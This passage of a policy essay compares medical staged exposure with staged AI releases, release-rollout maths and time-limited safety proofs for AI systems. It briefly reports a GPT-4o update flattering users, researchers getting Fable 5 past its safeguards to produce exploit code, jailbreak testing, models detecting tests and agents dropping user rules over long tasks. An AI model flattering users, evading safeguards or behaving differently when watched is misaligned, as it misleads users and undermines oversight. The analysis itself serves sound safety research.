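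A register designed for one harm can detect others poorly. TOUCH, the natalizumab programme, focuses on the brain infection PML. In *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis*, Sabol, Noxon and colleagues (2017) reported that the FDA's database held 95 American cases of melanoma, a skin cancer, among people taking the drug. Only 14 of these (15%) came entirely from TOUCH, and those reports contained a median of two of the eight clinical details the researchers wanted, such as the tumour's location and depth.

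However, TOUCH supplied useful further information on another 69 of the 95 cases after the FDA had received the first report from elsewhere. These reports contained a median of four of the eight details. It remains uncertain whether natalizumab causes melanoma, because the reports don't show how many cases would have occurred without the drug. Sabol and colleagues want TOUCH to collect information on cancers and to require a skin examination before treatment. Their version would try to track patients for only six months after they stop the drug, so it could still miss a cancer that appeared two years later.

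Clozapine's programme had a similar gap. The compulsory blood test counted white cells, but the drug can also inflame the heart muscle, as ASCP, a society of clinical psychopharmacologists, points out. Broader programmes are difficult to design because the law ties each restriction to a risk on the drug's label.

Much of the burden on patients comes from repeated tests and authorisations, which are useful only when doctors know what to test for. A register for unknown harms could be much simpler. It would need to record who received the drug, when and how much, and let researchers check those names against hospital, cancer and death records for many years after treatment ended. Patients would give up some privacy, but they would not miss a dose because a form was late.

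## How AI releases have been staged, and how long users have been followed

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can control access more closely than a drug company can. It decides which accounts may use the model and can switch it off for everyone within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this control. In 2026 they used it mainly to guard against a danger they had already identified, much as a REMS does for a medicine. The table lists some of the best-documented cases.

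| Release | First group | Length of the stage | Stated reason for caution | Test for wider access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone, but only for a small version | Nearly nine months | Fake news, spam and impersonation | Little sign of misuse |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A small share of ChatGPT users | Short trial, then three days on general release before withdrawal began | Routine quality check | Automated tests and users' ratings |
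| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Eight weeks until about 150 more could join; no public release | Hacking ability | Safeguards strong enough to block misuse |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The public | Three days, then a 19-day suspension | A way around its safeguards | A new safeguard and government approval |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Existing Mythos Preview users | Its successor was still limited to vetted users in October | Hacking ability | Vetting of each organisation |
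| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About 20 customers | 13 days | Government request and hacking ability | More testing and government approval |

### Two earlier releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company published a small version and withheld the largest because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

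OpenAI limited the size of the model it released but not the number of people exposed to it. Anyone could download each version, and the company could not count or recall the copies. Delaying the full model longer would have achieved little, because two outside researchers published their own replica of it in August.

OpenAI first tried its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on a small group of users, but their reactions were misleading. In a comparison with the old version, these users liked the update, and it also did well in automated tests. Some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising bad ideas and endorsing their doubts and anger. OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

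OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A larger trial with the same measure would probably not have helped, since people tend to like being flattered and rated the model higher as it flattered them more. The flattery was visible within days, but three days of general use could not show how months of it would affect someone's judgement or relationships.

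### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. All of these organisations were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and it made general access to models of this class depend on safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

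The restricted stage produced a lot of information, mostly about other people's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

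Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the open-source projects, which had fixed 75 of them. Some volunteers who maintain the code asked the company to slow down. The restriction gave them time, but Anthropic did not make wider access depend on how many flaws they had fixed.

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, to join Project Glasswing once they met its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a general release needed safeguards that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no developer yet had. A week later Anthropic judged its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. None of these announcements gives a numerical threshold for "robust enough", so outsiders could not check whether the model had passed.

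Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests, and found none. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with about one success per 330 hours of similar effort. This is only a rough guide, because testers vary widely in skill. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards such a technique in a short test.

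Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and it went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic replaced this with three levels of access for security professionals, each requiring a separate application. By then the purpose was to place a lasting restriction on who could use the riskiest abilities, rather than to hold the model back until results arrived.

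### The government suspends Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. In a statement that day, quoted in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

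Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but at least one outsider agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters he saw no risk that other public models did not already pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

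During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

The suspension shows that a developer can stop the use of a hosted model almost immediately, even after a public launch, which would be very useful if a late harm came to light. But the government acted on a laboratory demonstration, and neither it nor Anthropic was following users for signs of injury, so the 19 days produced a better filter but no evidence about late harm.

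### GPT-5.6 Sol and the executive order

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners, about 20 customers according to ABC News, and told the government who they were. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards held back misuse and whether ordinary users could still get their work done. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

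The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and general release began the next day. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), partners and expert organisations helped test and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. The announcement does not list the faults they found or separate the preview's contribution from earlier work, which included automated attacks that used about 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. It is therefore hard to tell how much anyone learned from the extra 13 days.

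President Trump had signed an executive order on such reviews on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

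The review of up to 30 days comes before the partner stage, so the public could wait much longer, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). All three figures are maximum delays, whereas staged exposure would need a minimum delay based on how long harms take to appear.

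The order rules out any compulsory licence. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that one exists anyway, since OpenAI agreed to a restricted launch two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. The group politically opposes the administration, but OpenAI's account supports it on one point, that the company would not have chosen this delay. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the scheme in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether it requires any data from the models' use.

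### How software firms calculate a gradual rollout

Software companies also widen access in steps for a more routine reason, to catch faults before they affect everyone. OpenAI spread the general release of GPT-5.6 over about 24 hours. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for doing this at the ride-hailing company Uber. Some users get a new feature while an equally large control group keeps the old version. A program continuously compares the groups and alerts the developers if the new version does worse. In the paper's example, the share of users with the feature rises from 1% to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% over five days.

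One version of the system sets the size of each step by limiting the risk of a large loss. Let N be the number of users with the feature, and let δ be the change it causes in the share of users who place an order. The feature then changes the number of orders by Nδ, which is negative if it does harm. The developer chooses a loss C and a probability R, and N may grow as long as

Pr(Nδ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R.

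In words, given the data so far, the chance of losing C orders or more must stay at or below R. To apply this, the program combines a starting guess about δ with the results to date. The outcome is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a share R in the lower tail (1.28 when R is 10%), the largest permitted N is

N = C/(zs − m).

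If m is larger than zs, the feature looks so good that the inequality sets no limit. (The formula as printed in the paper would allow no new users in that case.)

Suppose an app has 20,000 users, 70% of whom place an order, and its developer accepts a 10% chance of losing 100 or more orders. The developer initially guesses that a new feature will make no difference, give or take 2.8 percentage points. Each stage lasts a day.

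1. At first m is 0 and s is 0.0283, so N can be 100/(1.28 × 0.0283), or about 2,760 users.
2. If the two groups order at the same rate that day, s falls to 0.0113 and the limit rises to about 6,900.
3. After a second identical result, s is 0.0075 and the limit is about 10,400. The program stops at 10,000, because the other half of the users are the control group.
4. A separate test governs the last step. To have a 90% chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points, the developer needs about 7,900 users in each group. There are now 10,000 in each, so the feature goes to everyone.

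The rule works well if the feature lowers the order rate immediately. A measured fall of three points after the first day lowers the limit to about 2,500. More people than that already have the feature, so expansion stops.

Now suppose the feature does nothing for 60 days and then lowers the order rate by five points. The two groups look the same for the first three days, as they would with a harmless feature, so all 20,000 users have it by the fourth day. Two months later the app loses 1,000 orders, ten times the loss the developer wanted to avoid. If each stage had lasted more than 60 days, the fall would have shown in the first 2,760 users, and the rule would have halted the rollout after a loss of about 140 orders.

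The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but δ is the effect within one day, and the developer treats it as the whole effect. Zhao and colleagues were not trying to catch slow harms. They tested the rule in 200 simulated rollouts, using a week of real data with an added artificial change that averaged 5%. The rule detected the change after 44 hours on average, and losses exceeded the chosen limit in 12% of the runs, close to the 10% target. But the change was present from the user's first hour with the feature, so the trials could not show how well the rule works when a change appears late.

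Full release also ends the comparison, because nobody is left in the control group. If orders fall two months later, the developer cannot easily tell whether the feature, the season or a competitor is responsible. Leaving a few per cent of users on the old version for a year would preserve a comparison and have few drawbacks. It could show that a late harm exists, though it would not protect users on the new version.

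### How long researchers have followed chatbot users

Effects on a person's mood or friendships are harder to measure than an order rate because researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in a trial they published in 2025, in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

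People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to see less of other people. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of conversation but cannot show whether using a chatbot for a month makes people lonelier than not using one.

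The study's main limitation for detecting late harm is its length. If none of the 981 participants had developed some serious problem, the rule of three would put the risk at no more than about 1 in 330, but only for problems that appear within four weeks.

The 981 are also the people who completed the trial, so anyone who left because the chatbot was making them feel worse is missing from the results. A longer trial would lose more people. If 10% dropped out each month, 277 of the 981 would remain after a year, or about 31 in each group. At that rate, a year-long study would have to start with several thousand people to end with groups as large as these.

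Company records could cover longer periods more cheaply, but companies do not always keep them. For Mythos-class models, Anthropic requires its business customers to let it retain all traffic for 30 days, then deletes it in almost all cases. This is long enough to investigate most attacks, and there are good privacy reasons for not keeping people's conversations. But if a harm took three months to appear, the earliest conversations would usually be gone. A list of accounts, models and dates, like the simple patient register suggested for medicines, would reveal much less about each person than the conversations would, and could be kept for years.

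### How far ahead the first users were

How much warning a first group can give depends on how long it has a model before later users do. Customers in the GPT-5.6 preview had a lead of 13 days. The first Glasswing partners had used a Mythos-class model for 63 days when the public got Fable 5, and for 85 days when Fable 5 returned from suspension.

If such models caused some harm after six months of regular use, the first Glasswing users would have shown it in early October 2026. By then the public had been using Fable 5 for about three months since its return, so many people could still have stopped in time. With GPT-5.6, the first case would appear on 26 December, only two weeks before the first cases among the general public.

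Even the longer lead would help only if the first users were likely to suffer the harm. Glasswing's engineers used the model to search code for flaws. Their experience might show that people who rely on such a tool gradually lose their own skills, but it would be very unlikely to show how talking to a chatbot every evening for a year affects a lonely teenager.

Short stages make more sense for hacking risks, because a tester can try to misuse a model on the first day, and a few weeks are enough to improve a filter or begin repairing software. The 2026 releases are good evidence that companies can keep a powerful model within a small group for days or months, and can withdraw it quickly. But the developers widened access after testing safeguards, without waiting to see how the first users fared, so the releases don't show that long use is safe.

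## What a deployment cap adds to a safety proof with a time limit

Testers can miss a fault that they never happen to trigger, so some researchers want AI systems in high-risk uses to come with a mathematical guarantee as well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define an approach with three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
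2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

Suppose an AI system controls the boiler in a large building. The world model describes how the boiler's pressure responds to the burner, the weather and the tenants' hot water use. The specification requires the pressure to stay below a limit. The verifier shows that the chance of exceeding the limit in the next 30 days is at most 1 in 10,000.

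A safety rule for a boiler is fairly easy to formalise. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these methods but has changed its plans. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models improved faster than expected, which made developing specialised ones less useful. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's revised plan, adds that countries are now less likely to reach a timely agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". The agency moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

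### Why many guarantees expire

The safety proof in the boiler example covers 30 days. Proofs have such limits partly because longer periods take more computation to check. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that covers every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with that length. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) bounds the chance that an AI agent reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps from a given starting state.

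Small risks also add up over time. In one common method, the verifier gives every state a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any unsafe state. If the score starts at V and rises by at most c per day on average, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T days is at most V + cT. With V = 0.00001 and c = 0.000003, this upper bound is 1 in 10,000 after 30 days and about 1 in 900 after a year. For large enough T, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information.

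If the average score never rises, c is zero and the limit stays at V for all later time. This is an invariant proof. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) give the general rule in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*. If a score is at least 1 everywhere outside a region of states and does not rise on average inside it, the chance of ever leaving the region is at most the starting score.

They illustrate it with a gambler whose money goes up or down by one unit at a time. The same formula works for a simplified boiler whose pressure starts at 10 and each minute either falls by one unit, with probability 51%, or rises by one, with probability 49%. The boiler switches off for good at 0 and becomes unsafe at 100. The chance that the pressure ever reaches 100 is about 0.9%, however long the boiler runs. But if someone restarts it at 10 whenever it switches off, every restart adds another 0.9%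 risk, and the pressure will eventually reach 100.

Renewing a 30-day guarantee has a similar weakness. *AI Harness* (2026) points out that a constant chance of error at each step gives no guarantee over unlimited time. If the chance of error is limited to 1 in 10,000 per 30-day episode, the limit on the total chance reaches 100% after 10,000 episodes. If the limit halved with each episode, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000.

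Even an invariant proof covers only the properties in the specification. The controller may keep the pressure safe forever but still wear out the boiler by switching the burner on and off too often. *AI Harness* treats the omission of such a failure as an error in the specification, because nobody has assigned the failure a probability to include in the calculation.

### A thousand boilers for twelve episodes

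Suppose 1,000 buildings each use the controller for twelve 30-day episodes, or 12,000 episodes in all. At 1 in 10,000 per episode, the expected number of pressure violations is at most 1.2.

This holds only if the guarantee covers the state in which each episode begins. A proof usually covers a stated set of starting conditions, and the first episode may end outside that set, for example with a valve partly blocked. If 2% of the 11,000 later episodes began outside the set, 220 would have no guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. If it fails, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

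The bound of 1.2 expected violations holds whether or not the boilers fail independently, but independence affects whether failures are spread out or clustered. If the boilers fail independently, the chance of any violation during the year is at most 70%, and when violations occur there are usually one or two. If the boilers can only fail together, the chance is about 0.12%, but all 1,000 would fail at once.

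Assuming independence matters more if the developer did so to obtain the 1 in 10,000. Suppose each boiler has two safety sensors, and each misses 1 dangerous episode in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but if the same frost disables both sensors, the true rate could be 1 in 100. At that rate, if every episode were dangerous, the expected number of violations would be 120. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate limits that hold for AI agents however the parts are correlated.

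### What the cap limits

Suppose frequent switching destroys a boiler after 18 months. A 30-day proof about pressure does not protect against this, and renewing it every month does not help, because the world model does not track wear. By the time the first boiler fails, the others may be almost worn out.

A cap limits the total loss to the number of deployments allowed times the worst loss each can cause. If the worst outcome of each deployment is having to replace a boiler for £50,000, a cap of 1,000 limits the total loss to £50 million, even if nobody foresaw the problem.

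The calculation fails if one deployment can do unlimited damage. A controller with an open internet connection might spread malicious software to thousands of other systems, so a cap of 1,000, or even of one, would limit very little. A proof can support the cap by limiting what each deployment can do. Dalrymple and colleagues mention hardware that provably works only in one place, stops after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Specifying that a controller cannot send data outside the building is much easier than specifying that it does no harm, and the simpler guarantee also blocks harms that nobody has listed.

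A cap is also useful if the proof itself is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, combine the proved risk with the chance of a mistake. If p is the probability that the safety claim is correct, a the claimed risk and b the worst risk if the claim is wrong, the risk to plan for is

pa + (1−p)b.

Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of the boiler proof, and a faulty proof could mean a violation in 1 in 10 episodes. The risk per episode is then about 0.0011, which gives 13 expected violations in the year instead of 1.2. Proving a limit of 1 in a million per episode would only reduce the expected violations from 13 to 12, because almost all the risk comes from the 1% chance that the proof is wrong.

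That mistake would affect every copy. The expected total of 13 violations is roughly the average of a 99% chance of about one violation and a 1% chance of 1,200. A cap of 100 deployments reduces the 1,200 to 120. If somebody notices the violations and stops the deployments after the first month, the cap reduces the total from about 100 to 10.

### What a clean year teaches

If 1,000 deployments run for a year without any harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the share of deployments whose harm shows within a year. This adds little for pressure violations, because the proof already gave a smaller upper limit of 0.12% for twelve episodes. A year without harm is more useful as evidence about visible harms that the specification left out. It gives no information about harm that first appears in the second year.

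The 0.3% also assumes that each deployment is a separate observation. Copies of an AI model share their faults, but they can still count as separate observations if they run under different conditions. If an unusual type of valve triggers the fault, 1,000 different buildings provide 1,000 chances to find it. But if a record cold spell triggers it and all the buildings are in the same city, they will all fail or none will, so a mild winter counts as one observation however many boilers are running.

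The cluster correction Kaur applies to AI tests gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The table treats all 1,000 deployments as one cluster.

| Correlation between deployments | Equivalent number of independent deployments | Upper limit after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

A developer can reduce the correlation by choosing buildings in different climates and with different equipment. This is probably worth more than adding another 1,000 similar buildings. It would not help with a fault that appears everywhere on the same date.

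### Extending the horizon as the first group ages

Aviation already relies on a clean record to justify wider use. Regulators want no catastrophic failure during the life of an aircraft type, which may include hundreds of millions of flights, but there may be only about 1,000 test flights before approval. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that approval requires confidence only in the first six months or so, while the fleet is small. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

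Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead an accident-free record can justify confidence in self-driving vehicles. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% sure that the vehicles have no dangerous fault and wants about 95% confidence that no accident will happen. If the fleet stays the same size, that confidence can extend about five times as long as the record so far. If the fleet grows steadily from zero, it can extend only √6−1, or about 1.45, times as long, because more vehicles complete the same number of future trips sooner. In one of their examples, a fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the period from 7.2 years to 4.5.

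This calculation assumes that the chance of failure per trip stays the same, so it can be badly wrong about harms that appear late. If every boiler wears out after 18 months, a first year without failures would give a horizon of five more years, but all the boilers would fail six months into it.

A leading cohort can avoid that mistake, as it would with a drug. Suppose a leading cohort of 1,000 boilers gets the controller a year before another 20,000, and the 20,000 may keep using it only while the leading cohort remains free of harm. The table shows how this rule handles four faults, with months counted from the leading cohort's start.

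| Fault | First evidence | Effect on the 20,000 later boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Wears out 1 boiler in 100 after 18 months | About 10 cases in the cohort in month 18 | Only six months old, so most of the wear is avoidable |
| Wears out 1 boiler in 5,000 after 18 months | 18% chance of a case in the cohort | If the cohort shows none, about 4 cases in month 30 |
| Fails in a record cold spell, which comes in month 18 | All 21,000 fail together | No warning |
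| An update to every controller in month 12 causes wear 18 months later | Both groups show it in month 30 | No warning |

The cohort works well for a fairly common harm that depends on age. It gives no lead when the harm depends on the date, and updating every boiler at once removes the lead it had. The developer could update the cohort first and leave the other boilers on the old version for a year, but an urgent security fix cannot wait that long. Often the owner does not control the timing. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that outside suppliers may change a model without notice, so the assessed version may no longer be the one in use.

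Operating experience from before a change can still add to confidence in safety afterward. In an example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts with 80% confidence in a safety target. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, confidence is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 90%, but more scenarios from the old setting add very little. Using the old scenarios this way requires a reason to believe that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one.

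The limit on failures is also weaker over the longer horizon than over the original one. At the ages the cohort has passed, 1,000 independent boilers without a failure support a limit of 0.3% on the chance of failure, compared with the proof's limit of 1 in 10,000 per episode.

### Errors in the world model

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the most important uses. In a discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, one critic asked how anyone could build a model of human psychology that errs only on the side of caution.

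Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model should allow a set of possible human behaviours and that the verifier check the system against each one. This seems workable for the boiler, where the set could include every possible pattern of hot water use. It is much less promising for a chatbot that someone confides in every day. A set that covered every possible reaction would include those of a person whom almost any reply could hurt, so no useful chatbot would pass.

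The guarantee can also include the model's uncertainty directly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 100,000 per hour, this bound is 99.3% over the 720 hours of an episode, so model error could add a risk of 0.7%, about 70 times the proved limit. To keep the added risk down to 1 in 10,000, the model could be wrong no more than about once in seven million hours, a rate too low to confirm by observing a few boilers.

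Another critic called monitoring during use an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can show when it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to hand over to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model. But the monitor has to measure the right thing, since a pressure gauge, for example, will not detect wear.

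### Harm from many permitted steps

A system can also do damage through a long series of actions that each comply with the rules. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives gradual financial loss and creeping policy violations as examples from long-running AI agents. In the boiler example, if a burner wears out after 100,000 switches and the controller switches it 180 times a day, the burner lasts only about 18 months, even though no single switch breaks a rule.

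If engineers know about the problem, they can add a running total to the specification. A limit of 800 switches per 30-day episode would make the burner last more than ten years. For harms that depend on a lifetime total, the count must carry over from one episode to the next, because a proof that restarts the count each time would leave out the wear from earlier episodes.

The AI system also has to keep to the rules as its task gets longer. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes break a safety rule that a user gave many turns earlier, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5%. The paper's remedy reminds the agent of the rules that apply and uses a separate program to check each action before it takes effect.

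Such a program could enforce a limit on switching, but only if someone had thought to set one. Otherwise the first sign of trouble would be a burner that failed years early, and the deployment cap would limit how many other buildings had the same controller.

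## Where the medical hedge carries over to AI and where it fails

The boiler controller suits a deployment cap because each copy stays in one building, does one job and mainly affects the people there. Few AI systems are this contained. The table rates how well AI systems in general meet the conditions that staged exposure depends on.

| Condition | Verdict for AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can cap exposure | Holds for hosted models, fails for downloadable ones | A developer controls accounts but not copies |
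| The harm falls on the people under observation | Partly holds | Many systems affect people who never chose them |
| The harm shows in a small group | Holds for harm to single users, fails for harm that needs widespread use | A small trial leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged |
| The product stays the same | Fails | Developers release new versions within months |
| Observers can wait out the latency | Partly holds | Testers can speed up a machine but not a person |
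| First users resemble later ones | Fails so far | Developers have mostly chosen professionals |
| The product behaves the same when watched | Partly holds | Some models can detect a test |
| Observers notice the harm | Fails so far | Reporting systems look for incidents, not gradual change |
| Use can stop | Partly holds | Access can end in hours, but people may depend on it |
| Waiting costs less than it saves | Partly holds | The answer depends on how likely a late harm is |

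### Proposals to approve AI like drugs

Several people have proposed that governments approve AI systems much as the FDA approves drugs. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the US policy group AI Now Institute, draws on a meeting where former officials, doctors, computer scientists and others discussed the idea. It takes no side on whether to create a new agency, but concludes that drug-style approval fits a finished application, such as a tool that reads X-rays, better than the general model underneath. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular disease, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general model.

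The institute also finds that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when the company can't earn anything from it without approval, and much less afterwards. This is a problem for late harms, because the regulator is strongest before anyone can have seen the harm and weaker when the first cases appear. Staged exposure could help, since a company that needs permission for each step still has something to lose after the first.

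The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, sees more worth copying in the FDA's approach. In a passage that AI Now quotes, its report *Safe before Sale*, by Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein, praises the FDA for looking for risks from early design through to monitoring after sale. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* that approval would fit the most advanced models poorly if governments applied it in a simple way. They say the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread between people, and many companies can be involved in one system. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now also quotes, reject drug-style licensing as a "recipe for technological stagnation".

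Most of this debate is about whether a government should approve a model before release. Even a very careful review at that stage would miss harms that appear later, so the conditions for monitoring a model after release matter at least as much.

### Accounts and copies

The restricted releases of 2026 showed that a developer can cap the use of a model it hosts, which is harder to do with most medicines.

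Capping the number of customers may not keep exposure small. A preview for 20 customers could reach 200,000 people if each customer has 10,000 employees, and one employee may run hundreds of AI agents. The developer should cap the number of people if the model might harm its users, and the number of running copies if the model's own actions might do the damage. Limits on who may use a model are also harder to enforce than limits on number. Anthropic found this with the ban on foreign nationals described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A developer that wanted to keep children out of a first group would also struggle to check its users' ages.

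Downloadable models fail the condition because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall the copies. A developer could host the model for a year before publishing the weights, so that users of the hosted version form a leading cohort. That would give some warning of harm to ordinary users, but much less warning of harm from people who strip out the safeguards, which is far easier to do with a downloaded copy.

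A cap on customers also doesn't limit use by the developer's own staff. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested the reverse of a restricted release, in which the company with the best model should not use it for research on more advanced AI and everyone else should have access to it. Howard does not want to slow AI down, but argued that a company that does should start with itself. His proposal would expose the public to a new model at once, so it would not protect users from harms that appear late. But the complaint about unequal access is fair, because the first firms to get a powerful model may gain an advantage over their competitors, whereas a restricted drug rarely gives its first patients an advantage over other people.

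### People who never chose the system

A patient usually takes a drug for their own benefit, agrees to the risk and appears in the medical records if something goes wrong. Some drugs can also harm someone else, as isotretinoin can harm a fetus. With AI, it is common for the person at risk to be someone other than the user. AI Now distinguishes an AI system's users, who buy and run it, from its subjects, the people on whom they use it. The subjects often have less power and may not know that the system exists.

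Suppose an AI system is capped at 20 customers, all of them banks that use it to assess loans. If each bank receives 50,000 applications a year, the system can still judge a million applications a year. The banks may be very satisfied while some applicants suffer for years from a wrong refusal, and a study that follows the banks will not detect that harm.

The remedy is to cap the number of applicants and follow them. Banks already know who applied, so researchers could compare their later outcomes with those of applicants at other banks. The malaria vaccine pilot similarly followed whole areas, including children who never received the vaccine. But this works only if someone can identify the subjects in advance. If criminals use a model to break into computers, their victims could be anywhere, and no register of the model's users will include them.

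### Harm that needs widespread use

Some harms would not appear in a small group however long anyone watched it. Li and colleagues worry that if institutions all rely on similar AI recommendations, the same bias could affect many decisions. Suppose, for example, that a tool for screening job applicants wrongly rejects 1 good applicant in 20, always the same people. Suppose also that each applicant tries five employers at random, and that employers without the tool recognise good applicants.

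| Share of employers using the tool | Good applicants rejected by all five |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 2 million |
| 50% | 1 in 640 |
| 100% | 1 in 20 |

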